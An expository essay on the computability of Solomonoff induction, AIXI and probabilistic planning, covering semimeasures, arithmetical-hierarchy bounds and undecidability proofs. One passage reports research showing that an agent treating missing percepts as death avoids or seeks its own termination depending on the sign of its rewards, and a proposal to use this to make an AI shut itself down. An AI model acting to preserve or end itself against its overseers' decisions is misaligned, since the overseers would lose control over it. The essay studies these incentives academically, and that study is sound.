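A weaker oracle is enough for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s. Suppose an oracle could complete every partial program that outputs only 0s and 1s by supplying a 0 or 1 wherever the program gives no value. For C it might supply a 1 at position 27. The completed programs form a list of total functions that contains every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. The agent can use the oracle to compute any entry, so it can predict with Gold's method or a majority vote and make only finitely many errors. This approach goes back to Carl Jockusch's work in 1972.

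Some oracles of this kind are "low", which means that the halting problem for programs that use them is no harder than the ordinary one. A low oracle is never high, so it can be enough to predict every computable binary sequence but not to settle on a program for each. The two tasks differ because the agent predicts with completed programs, which need the oracle to run, whereas a learner has to name an ordinary program. Prediction does not strictly require the ability to complete programs, because a high oracle also works and some high oracles cannot complete every program. These two sufficient conditions do not determine whether a third kind of oracle would also work.

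This advantage disappears if the values can be any whole numbers. By the construction in Barzdin's theorem, a predictor that always answers and eventually predicts every total computable function yields a list containing all of them. For any total computable function *f*, the largest value at position *n* among the first *n* functions on the list is at least *f*(*n*) for all large enough *n*, so the oracle must be high.

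| Task | Oracle required |
|---|---|
| Settle on one correct program | A high one |
| Settle on one after finitely many questions | One that decides totality when combined with a halting oracle |
| Settle on one after a fixed number of questions | None is enough |
| Name only correct programs from some point on, possibly different ones | Some low oracles are enough |
| Always fit the data and name one correct program infinitely often, every other only finitely often | One that computes a function which no computable function eventually exceeds |
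| Predict sequences of 0s and 1s | One that completes partial programs, or a high one, is enough |
| Predict sequences of whole numbers | A high one |

Fortnow and colleagues proved the result about changing correct programs, but left open exactly which oracles are enough for it. Jain and Stephan proved the result about a recurring correct program for data that arrive in their natural order. In that case the agent has to wait long enough infinitely often, but not at every stage from some point on, because it can return to a theory it dropped too early.

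## Averaging over programs that may not halt

An agent can also average over all programs, including those that may never produce an answer. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. If a program stops producing output, its share of the probability is not assigned to any prediction, so the probabilities can sum to less than one. The agent therefore doesn't need to determine in advance which programs are total.

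### Letting probability go missing

Suppose the agent gives A, B, C and D the weights below and assigns the remaining 1/16 to other programs, which play no part here. It then observes twenty-six zeros.

| Program | Prior weight | Share after 26 zeros | Output at position 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 8/11 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | Already refuted |
| C | 1/8 | 2/11 | None |
| D | 1/16 | 1/11 | 0, after 111 steps |

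The first 0 rules out B, which leaves a total weight of 8/16 + 2/16 + 1/16 = 11/16. A and D both predict another 0, so the next 0 gets a probability of 9/11, or about 82%. No remaining program predicts a 1. C's 2/11 goes to neither value, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to only 9/11.

The 27th value is a 0. C gave it no probability, so C drops out as if it had predicted a 1. The remaining weight is 9/16, and the mixture gives another 0 at position 28 a probability of 1. Over the 27 zeros, the mixture loses log₂(16/9), or 0.83 bits, which is within the mixture's regret bound of 1 bit relative to A.

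These are the exact values, but the agent has to compute them. Until D produces an output for position 27, only A has done so, and the agent estimates the probability of another 0 as 8/11. The agent can't tell whether the other 3/11, the combined weight of C and D, will later be assigned to some value or will never be assigned.

### The universal mixture

A semimeasure is a function that gives each finite string *x* a number *ν*(*x*), at most 1 for the empty string, such that

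*ν*(*x*) ≥ *ν*(*x*0) + *ν*(*x*1).

For ordinary probabilities, the two sides are equal. In the example, after twenty-six zeros, the left side is 11/16 and the right side is 9/16.

The weights in the example could come from coin flips. If A has the code 0, B the code 10, C 110 and D 1110, a machine that reads fair coin flips until they form one of these codes will run A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and so on. The universal mixture, M, extends this to all programs. It uses a universal monotone machine, which reads its input once from left to right and cannot erase anything it has printed. M(*x*) is the probability that this machine prints a string beginning with *x* when its input is coin flips. An input of *l* bits adds 2⁻ˡ to M(*x*) if it makes the machine print *x* and no shorter beginning of it already does, so shorter programs get more weight.

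A program can approximate M(*x*) from below, which means it can compute estimates that never decrease and that converge to the true value. It dovetails through all inputs and adds 2⁻ˡ whenever an input of length *l* has made the machine print *x*. The estimate is never too high, but the agent doesn't know how far below M(*x*) it is. If M(*x*) is greater than 1/2, the agent will eventually find out, just as it eventually finds out that a halting program halts. If M(*x*) is 1/2 or less, the agent may never know.

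M avoids the diagonal argument because it is computable only in this weaker sense. A program can list all the monotone machines, and Sterkenburg explains that these machines correspond exactly to the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. M is a mixture of all these semimeasures, and a program can approximate it from below too, so M is itself on the list. The list of all programs avoids the diagonal argument for a similar reason, since it also includes programs that stop producing output.

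M also dominates everything on the list. If *l* bits of input are enough to make the universal machine imitate another machine, then M gives every string at least 2⁻ˡ times the probability that the other machine does (Young, 2026, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*). M's total log loss on any sequence is therefore at most *l* bits greater than the other machine's.

The average has to include programs that lose probability, although it would be neater without them. As Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can determine which programs never lose probability.

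The missing probability is also necessary for M to escape Putnam's argument. If the probabilities of all strings of length 27 added up to exactly 1, an agent could approximate them from below until its estimates added up to 0.99, and it would then know that each estimate was within 0.01 of the true value. It could reach any precision this way, so M would be computable and Putnam's argument would apply. Because an unknown amount is missing, the agent cannot tell when its estimates are close to the true values.

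### What to do with the missing part

Wyeth and Hutter describe three ways to interpret the missing 2/11. It could be the probability that the sequence ends after the 26th value. It could be a defect of the predictors, some of which have stopped working. Or it could represent ignorance, in which case the probability of another 0 is between 9/11 and 1, and the agent has no basis for a more precise figure. They know of no strong argument for the first interpretation, which matters mostly for an agent that has to act.

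Sterkenburg doubts that the missing probability represents anything. If the sequence might end, one could encode that possibility in the data, for example as a special pattern of 0s and 1s. On this view, semimeasures are used mainly because the mathematics requires them. This seems right, since the need for them comes from the halting problem and not from any evidence about sequences that end.

Another, practical objection to leaving the probability missing is that an agent whose probabilities do not add up to 1 will accept bets that together guarantee a loss (Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). In the example, the agent would consider 9/11 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the next value is 0, and would give away a ticket that pays 1 if the next value is 1. If it issues both tickets, it receives 9/11 and must pay out 1 whichever value comes next.

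Solomonoff's remedy was normalisation, which divides the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum at every step:

M-norm(*xa*) = M-norm(*x*) × M(*xa*) / (M(*x*0) + M(*x*1)),

where *a* is the next value. Silent programs then have no influence on the current prediction. In the example, 0 gets a probability of 1 and C's share disappears. Normalisation never makes a string less probable, so M-norm still dominates everything that M does. But as Wyeth and Hutter observe, there doesn't seem to be a canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. And since M-norm is an ordinary probability assignment, a program that could approximate it from below could compute it. Normalisation therefore gives up the weaker computability that M was designed to have.

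### Why the predictions are harder than the mixture

M has a similar problem even without normalisation. To predict, the agent needs M(*x*0)/M(*x*), the probability that the next value is 0 given the data *x*. Both M(*x*0) and M(*x*) can be approximated from below, but their ratio need not be, because improving the estimate of the numerator raises the ratio while improving the estimate of the denominator lowers it.

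To follow this in the example, we dovetail the programs in the order A, B, C, D. Each program prints its outputs one after another, and we count one step for each output of A or C and one for each application of the Collatz rule in D.

| Stage | What happens | Estimate for 26 zeros | Estimate for 27 zeros | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | A prints its 26th zero | 8/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | A prints its 27th zero | 8/16 | 8/16 | 1 |
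| 28 | C prints its 26th zero | 10/16 | 8/16 | 0.80 |
| 279 | D prints its 26th zero | 11/16 | 8/16 | 0.73 |
| 390 | D prints its 27th zero | 11/16 | 9/16 | 0.82 |

The estimates in the middle columns only rise, while the ratio rises, falls twice, then rises again. An agent that stops at stage 28 has a ratio closer to the correct value of 0.82 than one that stops at stage 280.

Sterkenburg proves that no method can approximate M's predictions from below. The proof uses Putnam's construction, which repeats one value until the predictor favours it, then adds the other value and starts again. The construction needs only lower bounds on the predictor's probabilities. If a program could approximate M's predictions from below, the construction would therefore give a computable sequence that M never learns. This is impossible because M learns every computable sequence.

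The proof depends on a lower bound that stays valid once it has passed one half. An estimate of M's prediction can pass one half and later fall back, so a program that used such estimates in the same procedure might add the other value in the wrong places.

M's predictions are still limit computable, since the two estimates settle and so does their ratio. But accepting all limit computable predictors as legitimate does not yield a universal one among them either, as Sterkenburg explains. Limit computable predictors are those that a program with a halting oracle can compute, and the original diagonal argument works for programs with that oracle. Moving further up the arithmetical hierarchy does not help, because one of the two diagonal arguments applies at every level.

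### The cost of removing the partial programs

We could avoid losing probability by defining a version of M that leaves out every program whose output ends. The new probability of a string is the limit, as *n* grows, of the total probability that M gives to the string's continuations of length *n*. A program that stops after finitely many values eventually contributes nothing to this total.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) determines how hard each version is. For each one, the table gives the level in the arithmetical hierarchy of the question "Is this probability greater than a given fraction?"

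| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next value |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁ (approximable from below) | Δ₂ (limit computable) |
| M, normalised | Δ₂ | Δ₂ |
| M without programs whose output ends | Π₂ | Δ₃ |
| The same, normalised | Δ₃ | Δ₃ |

None of these levels can be lowered in general, although for the last two rows Leike and Hutter prove this only for specially built universal machines. An agent with a halting oracle could compute M's predictions to any precision. If the universal machine is one of those specially built ones, the agent could not do the same for the version without partial programs, which would require an oracle for totality.

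In the four-program example with C removed, the probability of twenty-six zeros is 9/16 if the Collatz conjecture is true and 8/16 if it is false, because D stays in the mixture only if it never stops. The extra difficulty is that finding even this one probability requires answering a question about totality.

Leike and Hutter's proof extends this to every program at once. For each *n*, they take a program that prints *n* + 1 ones and a zero, then tests a condition for 0, 1, 2 and so on, printing another 0 after each success. We can take the condition to be that program *n* halts on that input, so the output is endless exactly if program *n* is total. They build a universal machine that runs this program when its coin flips are *n* + 1 ones followed by a zero. The machine reserves the remaining half of its inputs for all ordinary programs, including each one both as it is and with its output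 inverted.

Ordinary programs therefore contribute equally to any string and its inverse. For *n* = 3, the probabilities of 11110 and 00001 can differ only because of the special program. They differ by 1/32 if program 3 is total and are equal if it isn't. A program that could approximate these probabilities in the limit could also decide totality in the limit, which is impossible.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal must be at least limit computable to be a useful guide to practical research. M and its normalised form are limit computable, but the versions that exclude partial programs are not.

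A less demanding way to handle programs that fail to answer uses only a halting oracle, which lets an agent check whether a program answers on all data up to a given length. The agent uses the program's predictions up to the first length at which it fails, and fair coin flips from then on. C then predicts twenty-six zeros followed by coin flips, and the mixture gives the next bit a probability of 10/11 of being 0 and 1/11 of being 1, which sum to 1. Every predictor in this mixture is computable, because programs that always answer are unchanged and the others are used only up to a finite length. The whole mixture is limit computable, since a program with a halting oracle can compute it.

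This supports a point Sterkenburg makes about M. If we no longer require the predictor to be computable, it is unclear why we should prefer M to a plain mixture of computable predictors, which gives proper probabilities and rests on a more natural assumption about the data. M has the advantage that its probabilities for whole strings can be approximated from below, but an agent predicts with ratios of these probabilities, and the ratios cannot be approximated from below.

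### The case for M as an ideal

Solomonoff thought M could be a "gold standard" for induction even though no one can compute it. In the abstract of a 2009 paper, reprinted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he wrote that its incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Young likewise argues that it helps to know how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before trying to solve it with less.

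M has strong guarantees when a computable random source generates the data. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Leike and Hutter also cite a bound on its errors. If a predictor that knows the source makes *E* errors, M makes at most *E* plus a multiple of √*E*.

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) constructs a sequence on which some versions of M do not converge, even though the sequence is Martin-Löf random for its source, meaning that it passes every effective statistical test of whether it came from that source.

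Defenders can also answer the objection that nature may not be computable. The dominance bound requires the rival predictor to be computable, but it makes no assumption about where the data come from. M's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant. If a person's method of prediction is computable and takes 10,000 bits to describe to the universal machine, M's total loss can never exceed that person's by more than 10,000 bits, even in a world that no program could simulate. Sterkenburg compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which was that it succeeds if any method does.

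The claim is correct, but it covers only the total loss. Suppose two devices show the same uncomputable series of digits, one just after the other, so that every second value repeats the one before it. A simple predictor gives each of the first device's values a probability of one half and is certain of the second device's. It loses 1,000 bits on 2,000 values, and M loses at most a constant more. Even so, M may never become certain of the repeated values. Leike and Hutter use an earlier theorem that, for some sequences of this kind, M's probability for the repeated value falls below some fixed level under 1 infinitely often.

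M's losses on the second device then grow without limit. To stay within the bound, M must do better than coin flips on the first device by nearly as much or more. The bound on the total gives no guarantee to an agent that cares only about the second device. The theorem concerns M without normalisation.

### Neth's dilemma

M depends on the choice of universal machine. On a machine that gives A a one-bit code, twenty-six zeros make another 0 very likely. Another machine might give its shortest code to a program that prints twenty-six zeros and then only 1s, and M defined on that machine would predict a 1. Defenders usually reply that such differences disappear with more data. Any two versions of M dominate each other, so their predictions almost surely converge.

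Young proves that a mixture of all versions of M, with a weight for every universal machine, is itself a version of M, so averaging over the universal machines does not remove the choice of universal machine. The universal machines cannot be listed, since no program can decide which machines are universal, but this does not matter because including other machines gives the same class of mixtures.

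The usual reply to M's incomputability is that an agent can use a computable approximation. The usual reply to M's dependence on the choice of universal machine is that predictions based on different machines converge. Neth argues that these two replies undermine each other. A computable approximation is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, and then they are not guaranteed ever to agree.

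Two predictors can disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Suppose the first treats every value as a fair coin flip, while the second divides its weight equally between coin flips and program A. Before any data, their largest disagreement is about whether all the values will be 0, which the first gives a probability of 0 and the second a probability of 1/2. After twenty-six zeros, the first still gives it 0 and the second gives it more than 99.99999%, so they disagree almost completely. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart: if one predictor gives positive probability to something that another gives probability 0, it must also give positive probability to this kind of polarisation.

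Approximations that rule out the same possibilities converge, so we could accept only those. But they would all exclude some computable sequences from the start, and M was supposed to avoid such assumptions. Neth also considers an agent that adopts M itself as its prior and uses approximations only to calculate and report its probabilities. This would avoid the dilemma, but a physical agent can only compute, so it seems doubtful that it could have an uncomputable prior in any meaningful sense.

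### When to stop approximating

Sterkenburg (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the agent's deadline. An agent that approximates M's prediction must decide in every round when to stop and use its current estimate. In the example, it might stop at stage 28, 280 or 400. If a program can make these decisions, the agent as a whole is a computable predictor and is no longer universal. If no program can make them, the agent cannot obtain M's predictions, even though a program can approximate them.

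Imposing a time limit and then raising it recovers M in the limit, so a defender could argue that M can serve as an ideal that agents approach with more computing time, even if they never reach it. However, Sterkenburg points out that every computable predictor, even one that always answers one half, counts as an approximation of M for some choice of universal machine and time limit. The advice to approximate M therefore rules out no computable predictor, and it does not help an agent choose between two approximations before the next value arrives. In Sterkenburg's view, the advice reduces roughly to including as many hypotheses as possible, which hardly requires the mathematics.

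That judgment seems slightly too harsh, because the bound that makes M attractive also holds for computable mixtures of listed predictors. The agent can use the theory of M to decide how to combine the predictors it has listed, but it has to choose the list itself, and that choice is an assumption about the data.

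## Choosing actions with theories that may not halt

Unlike a predictor's forecasts, an agent's actions affect what it observes next. To choose well, the agent has to predict the consequences of each available action, including the ones it will reject. If its theories are programs, some may return a prediction for one action and run forever for another.

### The agent AIXI

The standard model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and plans with a Bayesian mixture of them all.

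The agent and its environment take turns. At step *t* the agent takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a percept *e*ₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts. A policy maps each history of actions and percepts to the next action.

An environment *ν* gives each series of percepts a probability that depends on the agent's actions so far. As with the programs in the mixture M, an environment may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. AIXI averages over all environments that a program can approximate from below, with more weight on simpler ones:

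*ξ*(*e*₁…*e*ₜ | *a*₁…*a*ₜ) = *w*₁*ν*₁(*e*₁…*e*ₜ | *a*₁…*a*ₜ) + *w*₂*ν*₂(*e*₁…*e*ₜ | *a*₁…*a*ₜ) + …

The value of a policy from step *t* onward is a weighted average of its expected future rewards:

value = [*γ*(*t*) × expected reward at *t* + *γ*(*t* + 1) × expected reward at *t* + 1 + …] / [*γ*(*t*) + *γ*(*t* + 1) + …].

The discounts *γ* have a finite sum, and values are divided by the sum of the remaining discounts so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. A percept that never arrives adds nothing to the value. AIXI takes the action with the highest value, assuming that it will also choose optimally later. To find this action, it would have to search a tree of possible futures, taking the maximum over its own actions and the average over the environment's responses.

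### Where uncomputability enters

The mixture *ξ* is uncomputable for the same reason as M. A program can approximate *ξ* from below, but the probability of the next percepts given the agent's history is only limit computable, like M's predictions.

AIXI also has to consider an infinite future. If each step counts half as much as the one before, everything after the next ten steps makes up less than 0.1% of the total. An agent that knows its environment can therefore search ten steps ahead and ignore the rest. With two actions and four percepts at each step, the search tree has about a billion branches, so the search is finite. For AIXI, the infinite horizon does not raise the level of difficulty any further, because rewards are never negative. Looking further ahead can only increase the total, so a program can still approximate it from below. The best achievable value is therefore limit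 computable.

Without discounting, there may be no best policy. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, the agent is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward for doing so at step *t* is 1 − 1/*t*. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

The remaining difficulty is that two actions may be exactly tied. Suppose a sure action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a test action gives 1 at each step until some program halts, and 0 from then on. The agent knows this and can compute the reward at any step. The two actions are tied only if the program never halts. If the program is D on input 27, the test action gives no reward from step 111 on. When each step counts half as much as the last, the test action loses about 7.7 × 10⁻³⁴ of the total value. An agent that always takes a best action, and takes the test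 action in ties, would take the test action exactly when the program never halts. If it could do this for every program, it would solve the halting problem.

If the environment may stop producing percepts, testing for a tie can be as hard as deciding totality. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) constructs such an environment. In a version of it, the sure action again gives reward 1 forever. If the agent takes the test action, the environment selects position *i* with probability 2⁻ⁱ, runs a given program on it, and gives reward 1 forever if the program halts. If the program never halts, the agent receives no further percepts. The value of the test action is therefore the total probability of the positions where the program halts.

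| Program | Value of the test action | Shortfall from the sure action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | None |
| C | 1 − 2⁻²⁶ | About 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| D | 1 if the Collatz conjecture is true | None, or less than 2 to the power −10²¹ |

An agent that breaks ties in favor of the test action takes that action exactly when the program is total. Breaking ties in favor of the sure action would avoid the difficulty here, but swapping the two actions would bring it back.

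### Accepting a small loss

The shortfalls in the table are tiny, so an agent that accepts a small loss does not need to know whether they are zero. A policy is *ε*-optimal if its value is always within *ε* of the best possible.

Such an agent can keep improving its estimates of two actions' values and switch its intended action only when the other's estimate is higher by more than a fixed margin. Both estimates converge, so the agent switches only finitely many times, even if the values are equal. Without the margin, it might alternate forever between two tied actions as their estimates fluctuated. Using smaller margins at later steps keeps the total loss below *ε*.

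Exact optimality is one level harder because the agent must determine whether one limit-computable value is at least as large as another, which is a Π₂ question. Leike and Hutter give the following upper bounds.

| What the agent knows | Optimal policy | *ε*-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| The true environment, which is computable and never stops | Δ₂ (limit computable) | Δ₁ (computable) |
| The true environment, which may stop answering | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
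| Only the universal mixture (AIXI) | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

The totality example shows that the Δ₃ in the second row cannot be lowered in general. The lower bound for AIXI is weaker, since Leike and Hutter prove only that some versions are at least as hard as the halting problem. An *ε*-optimal AIXI is limit computable, which they require of a useful ideal.

### An environment that pays for disobedience

AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines its mixture. Leike and Hutter prove this with an environment that rewards the agent only for departing from its own policy.

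Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. We could then build an environment *μ* that runs this program alongside the agent. As long as the agent's actions match the program's, *μ* gives a reward of 0. From the first step where they differ, it gives a reward of 1 on every step. Since *μ* is computable, it has some positive weight in the mixture, say 1/1,000.

If AIXI acts in *μ*, it follows its own policy, so its reward is always 0. Hutter had already proved that the value AIXI expects from its own policy converges to the policy's true value, which here is 0. AIXI therefore eventually expects less than 1/1,000 from continuing to follow the policy. But *μ* has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least 1/1,000, and any departure from the policy would be worth 1 in *μ*. Departing is therefore worth at least 1/1,000 in the mixture, which is more than AIXI expects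 from following the policy. This contradicts the policy's optimality, so no program computes the policy.

The construction resembles Putnam's, but the environment rewards an action other than the one the agent chooses, instead of contradicting a prediction. It doesn't defeat the real AIXI, because we have no program for AIXI's policy and so cannot build *μ* as a computable environment.

The same argument shows that any computable policy eventually falls short of the best value by at least nearly the weight of its own *μ*. That weight may be very small, since a longer program for the policy usually makes *μ* more complex. The argument therefore leaves open whether some computable policy is *ε*-optimal for a fixed *ε*.

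### A sure half or a possible one

For some universal machines, no computable policy is even approximately optimal. Leike and Hutter prove this with a mixture that gives weight 1/2 to a special environment and 1/8 to the ordinary universal mixture. The new mixture is also universal because it includes every environment.

The special environment behaves like the ordinary mixture until the agent has observed a string of ones followed by a zero, where the number of ones identifies a program. From then on, a sure action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. A test action gives a reward of 1 at every step if the program halts. If the program doesn't halt, the agent receives no further percepts after the test action. The program's running time does not reduce the reward, because the agent's next step begins only when a percept arrives.

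| Contribution of the special environment | Program halts | Program never halts |
|---|---|---|
| Test action | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 0 |
| Sure action | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| Better action's lead | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The ordinary mixture also affects the two values, but its weight is 1/8, so it can reduce the lead by at most 1/8. This leaves the better action always ahead by at least 1/8. The weights add to only 5/8, and scaling them to 1 would widen the gap. A policy that is always within 1/9 of the best value must take the better action every time. If such a policy were computable, we could give it the history for any program and learn from its action whether that program halts.

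An agent can still approximate the right choice in the limit. If the program is D on input 27, the estimates favour the sure action until D halts at step 111, and the test action afterwards. But an agent that has to act after 100 steps takes the sure 1/2 and misses the reward of 1 that the test action would have earned. It can't undo that action even if it later revises its estimate.

This theorem covers approximate choice, while the previous one covers only exact optimality. But it depends on a specially built universal machine, and Leike and Hutter leave open whether it holds for every universal machine, as the previous theorem does.

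### Two ways to value a world that may end

In both constructions, a silent environment gives no further reward, because the definition of value used so far counts each reward when it arrives. Hutter's original definition instead takes the total reward up to step *m*, averages over only those histories that reach step *m*, and then lets *m* grow without limit. Rewards therefore count only if the environment continues forever.

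Leike and Hutter compare the definitions on a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a small reward *ε*, and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. If *ε* is 0.01 and each step counts half as much as the one before, the values are as follows.

| Action | Rewards count when they arrive | Rewards count only if the world continues |
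|---|---|---|
| Receive 1, then the world ends | 0.5 | 0 |
| Receive 0.01, then the world continues | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Under the original definition, the agent chooses a hundredth of the reward it could have had. This happens however small *ε* is, so the agent does not maximise expected reward. The choice would be reasonable for an agent that valued survival for its own sake, but AIXI is meant to maximise only reward.

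The original definition is also harder to compute. Optimal policies rise to Δ₄ and *ε*-optimal ones to Δ₃, because the agent has to know which environments never stop. A program can eventually confirm that an environment has reached a given step, but not that it will always continue. The version of M that leaves out partial programs has the same difficulty. For a specially built universal machine, even an *ε*-optimal AIXI would have to solve problems as hard as totality, so it would not be limit computable. The difficulty disappears if the agent has a fixed finite lifetime, for which Leike and Hutter find the same levels under both definitions.

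### Missing probability as death

An agent that counts rewards when they arrive treats a theory that stops producing percepts as if it predicted no further reward. Suppose C, one of the agent's theories of its environment, produces percepts for 26 steps and then nothing. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the end of C's percepts as the agent's death, since an agent that receives no percept takes no further action. They prove that every policy keeps the same value if we assign the missing probability to a state that the agent can never leave and where the reward is always 0.

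The agent thus behaves as if death had a reward of 0, even though nobody chose that number. Subtracting the same amount from every reward ordinarily doesn't change which policy is best, but here it can, because the implicit reward for death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative (and some other action has positive value), but seeks it if all rewards are negative. They suggest that designers might use this to make an AI system shut itself down once it became capable enough to be dangerous, but acknowledge that such a system would pose its own risks.

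An agent that doesn't know its environment also becomes too confident that it will survive. Suppose it has two theories with equal prior weight, identical except that one includes a 10% chance at each step that no further percept arrives. The agent survives 26 steps, which had a probability of 6.5% under the risky theory. That theory now has about 6% of the weight, so the agent estimates its risk of death at the next step as 0.6%, although the risk is still 10% if the risky theory is true.

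Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the history it experiences, even if the true risk never falls. Only the agent's death could count in favour of a theory that predicts a high risk, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. But AIXI need not conclude that every action is safe. If it never takes an action that leads off a cliff, its survival is no evidence against the theory that the cliff is deadly.

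### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter work out how an agent could choose actions if the missing probability represents ignorance. The agent considers every probability distribution that assigns the missing probability to some continuation, and values each policy by how well it does under the worst of these distributions. This worst-case value is called a Choquet integral.

The two readings can lead to different choices. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance each time of producing no percept. Suppose the agent either always takes the safe action or always takes the risky one, and the reward at step *t* has weight 2⁻ᵗ. The last row of the table subtracts 3 from the rewards in the second row.

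| Rewards that are possible at any step | Always safe | Always risky, silence as death | Always risky, silence as ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| −2 or −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −5/3 |

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, so treating silence as death and treating it as ignorance give the same value. Wyeth and Hutter prove this in general, and it explains why the usual definition of value works under either interpretation. If every percept must carry a reward of at least 1, the agent that treats silence as ignorance expects at least 1 per step after a silence and prefers the risky policy. Subtracting 3 from every reward does not change that agent's preference, but it reverses the preference of the agent that treats silence as death.

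Treating silence as ignorance seems more reasonable, since C's failure at position 27 is not evidence that the world ends there. Assuming the worst is harder to justify. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not require pessimism, and that a well-founded way to normalise the probabilities might be better.

Their approach does have a computational advantage. Under suitable conditions on the utility function, a program can approximate the worst-case value from below. Under the death reading, a program generally cannot approximate the value from below when rewards may be negative. This advantage does not lower the level of the *ε*-optimal policies, because the argument for those only requires limit computable values.

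Missing probability can also mislead an agent that seeks information. Leike and Hutter describe an agent with two equally likely theories and two actions. After the first action, one theory gives percept 0 and the other gives percept 1, each with probability 0.1. After the second action, both theories give percept 0 with probability 0.5. The remaining probability in each case is that of no percept. An agent that maximises the entropy of its next percept without normalising scores the first action at about 0.43 bits and the second at 0.5, so it chooses the second, which cannot distinguish the theories. With normalisation, the first action scores 1 bit and the second 0, so the agent chooses the first.

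AIXI may also explore too little to discover the best policy, but seeking information can make up for this. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores whenever it expects to learn enough, and otherwise pursues reward. Leike and Hutter give a limit computable version. Its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every computable random environment, provided the discounts meet a condition that a constant discount rate satisfies.

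### Planning when the environment is known

An agent can face undecidable questions even if it knows its environment and needs no theories that may stop. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the environment is in one of finitely many states. Each action changes the state with known probabilities, but the agent's observations may not reveal the state. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can always determine whether there is a plan that succeeds with a probability above a given threshold.

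In the simplest case, the agent observes nothing, so its plan is just a string of actions. The environment then works like a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string and changes state at random after each symbol. The planning question becomes whether the automaton accepts some string with probability above the threshold.

One proof, by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton, encodes the halting problem in such an automaton. The string is supposed to be a record of a run that halts. The automaton has too little memory to check the record completely, so it makes random checks, and the string repeats the record many times to make these checks more reliable. If the run halts, some string passes with high probability. If it never halts, every string is a false record and probably fails. The agent could test longer and longer plans, but without knowing whether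 the run halts, it wouldn't know when to stop.

The question can be undecidable even when the environment is very small. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) describes a single 11-state automaton for which it is undecidable when only the probabilities of the starting state vary. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) reduces this to 7 states and 5 symbols.

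How much this matters in practice depends on whether the agent discounts future rewards. With discounting, it can approximate the best value to any precision by looking far enough ahead, as *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) explains. It can therefore confirm that the value is above or below a threshold whenever either is true. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that values above the threshold can be confirmed in a wider class of problems that includes games. The calculation runs forever only if the value exactly equals the threshold, so with discounting the undecidability again comes from ties.

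Without discounting, even approximation is impossible in general. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* notes that, by Condon and Lipton's result, no algorithm can always distinguish a best chance of success above 2/3 from one below 1/3. An algorithm can, however, determine whether some strategy succeeds with probability 1. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) adds that no algorithm can in general approximate the best long-run value for an agent that observes nothing. The 1999 abstract by Madani and colleagues claimed that approximation was undecidable without excepting discounted rewards, but *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) limits that claim to undiscounted objectives.

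### When utility has no upper limit

Discounted rewards between 0 and 1 also prevent AIXI's expected utility from being infinite or undefined. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considers an agent that gives every total computable environment a positive probability and whose utility depends on its entire sequence of perceptions. If a program can find, for any given bound, perceptions that guarantee utility above it, then every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility.

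The proof uses a function that grows too fast for any program to compute. Let *B*(*n*) be the largest output that any of the first *n* programs gives on input 0, ignoring those that never halt. For any total computable function *f*, we can write a program that finds its own number *m* and outputs *f*(*m*) + 1, so *B*(*m*) is greater than *f*(*m*). Padding the program with unused code gives infinitely many such *m*, so *B* exceeds *f* infinitely often.

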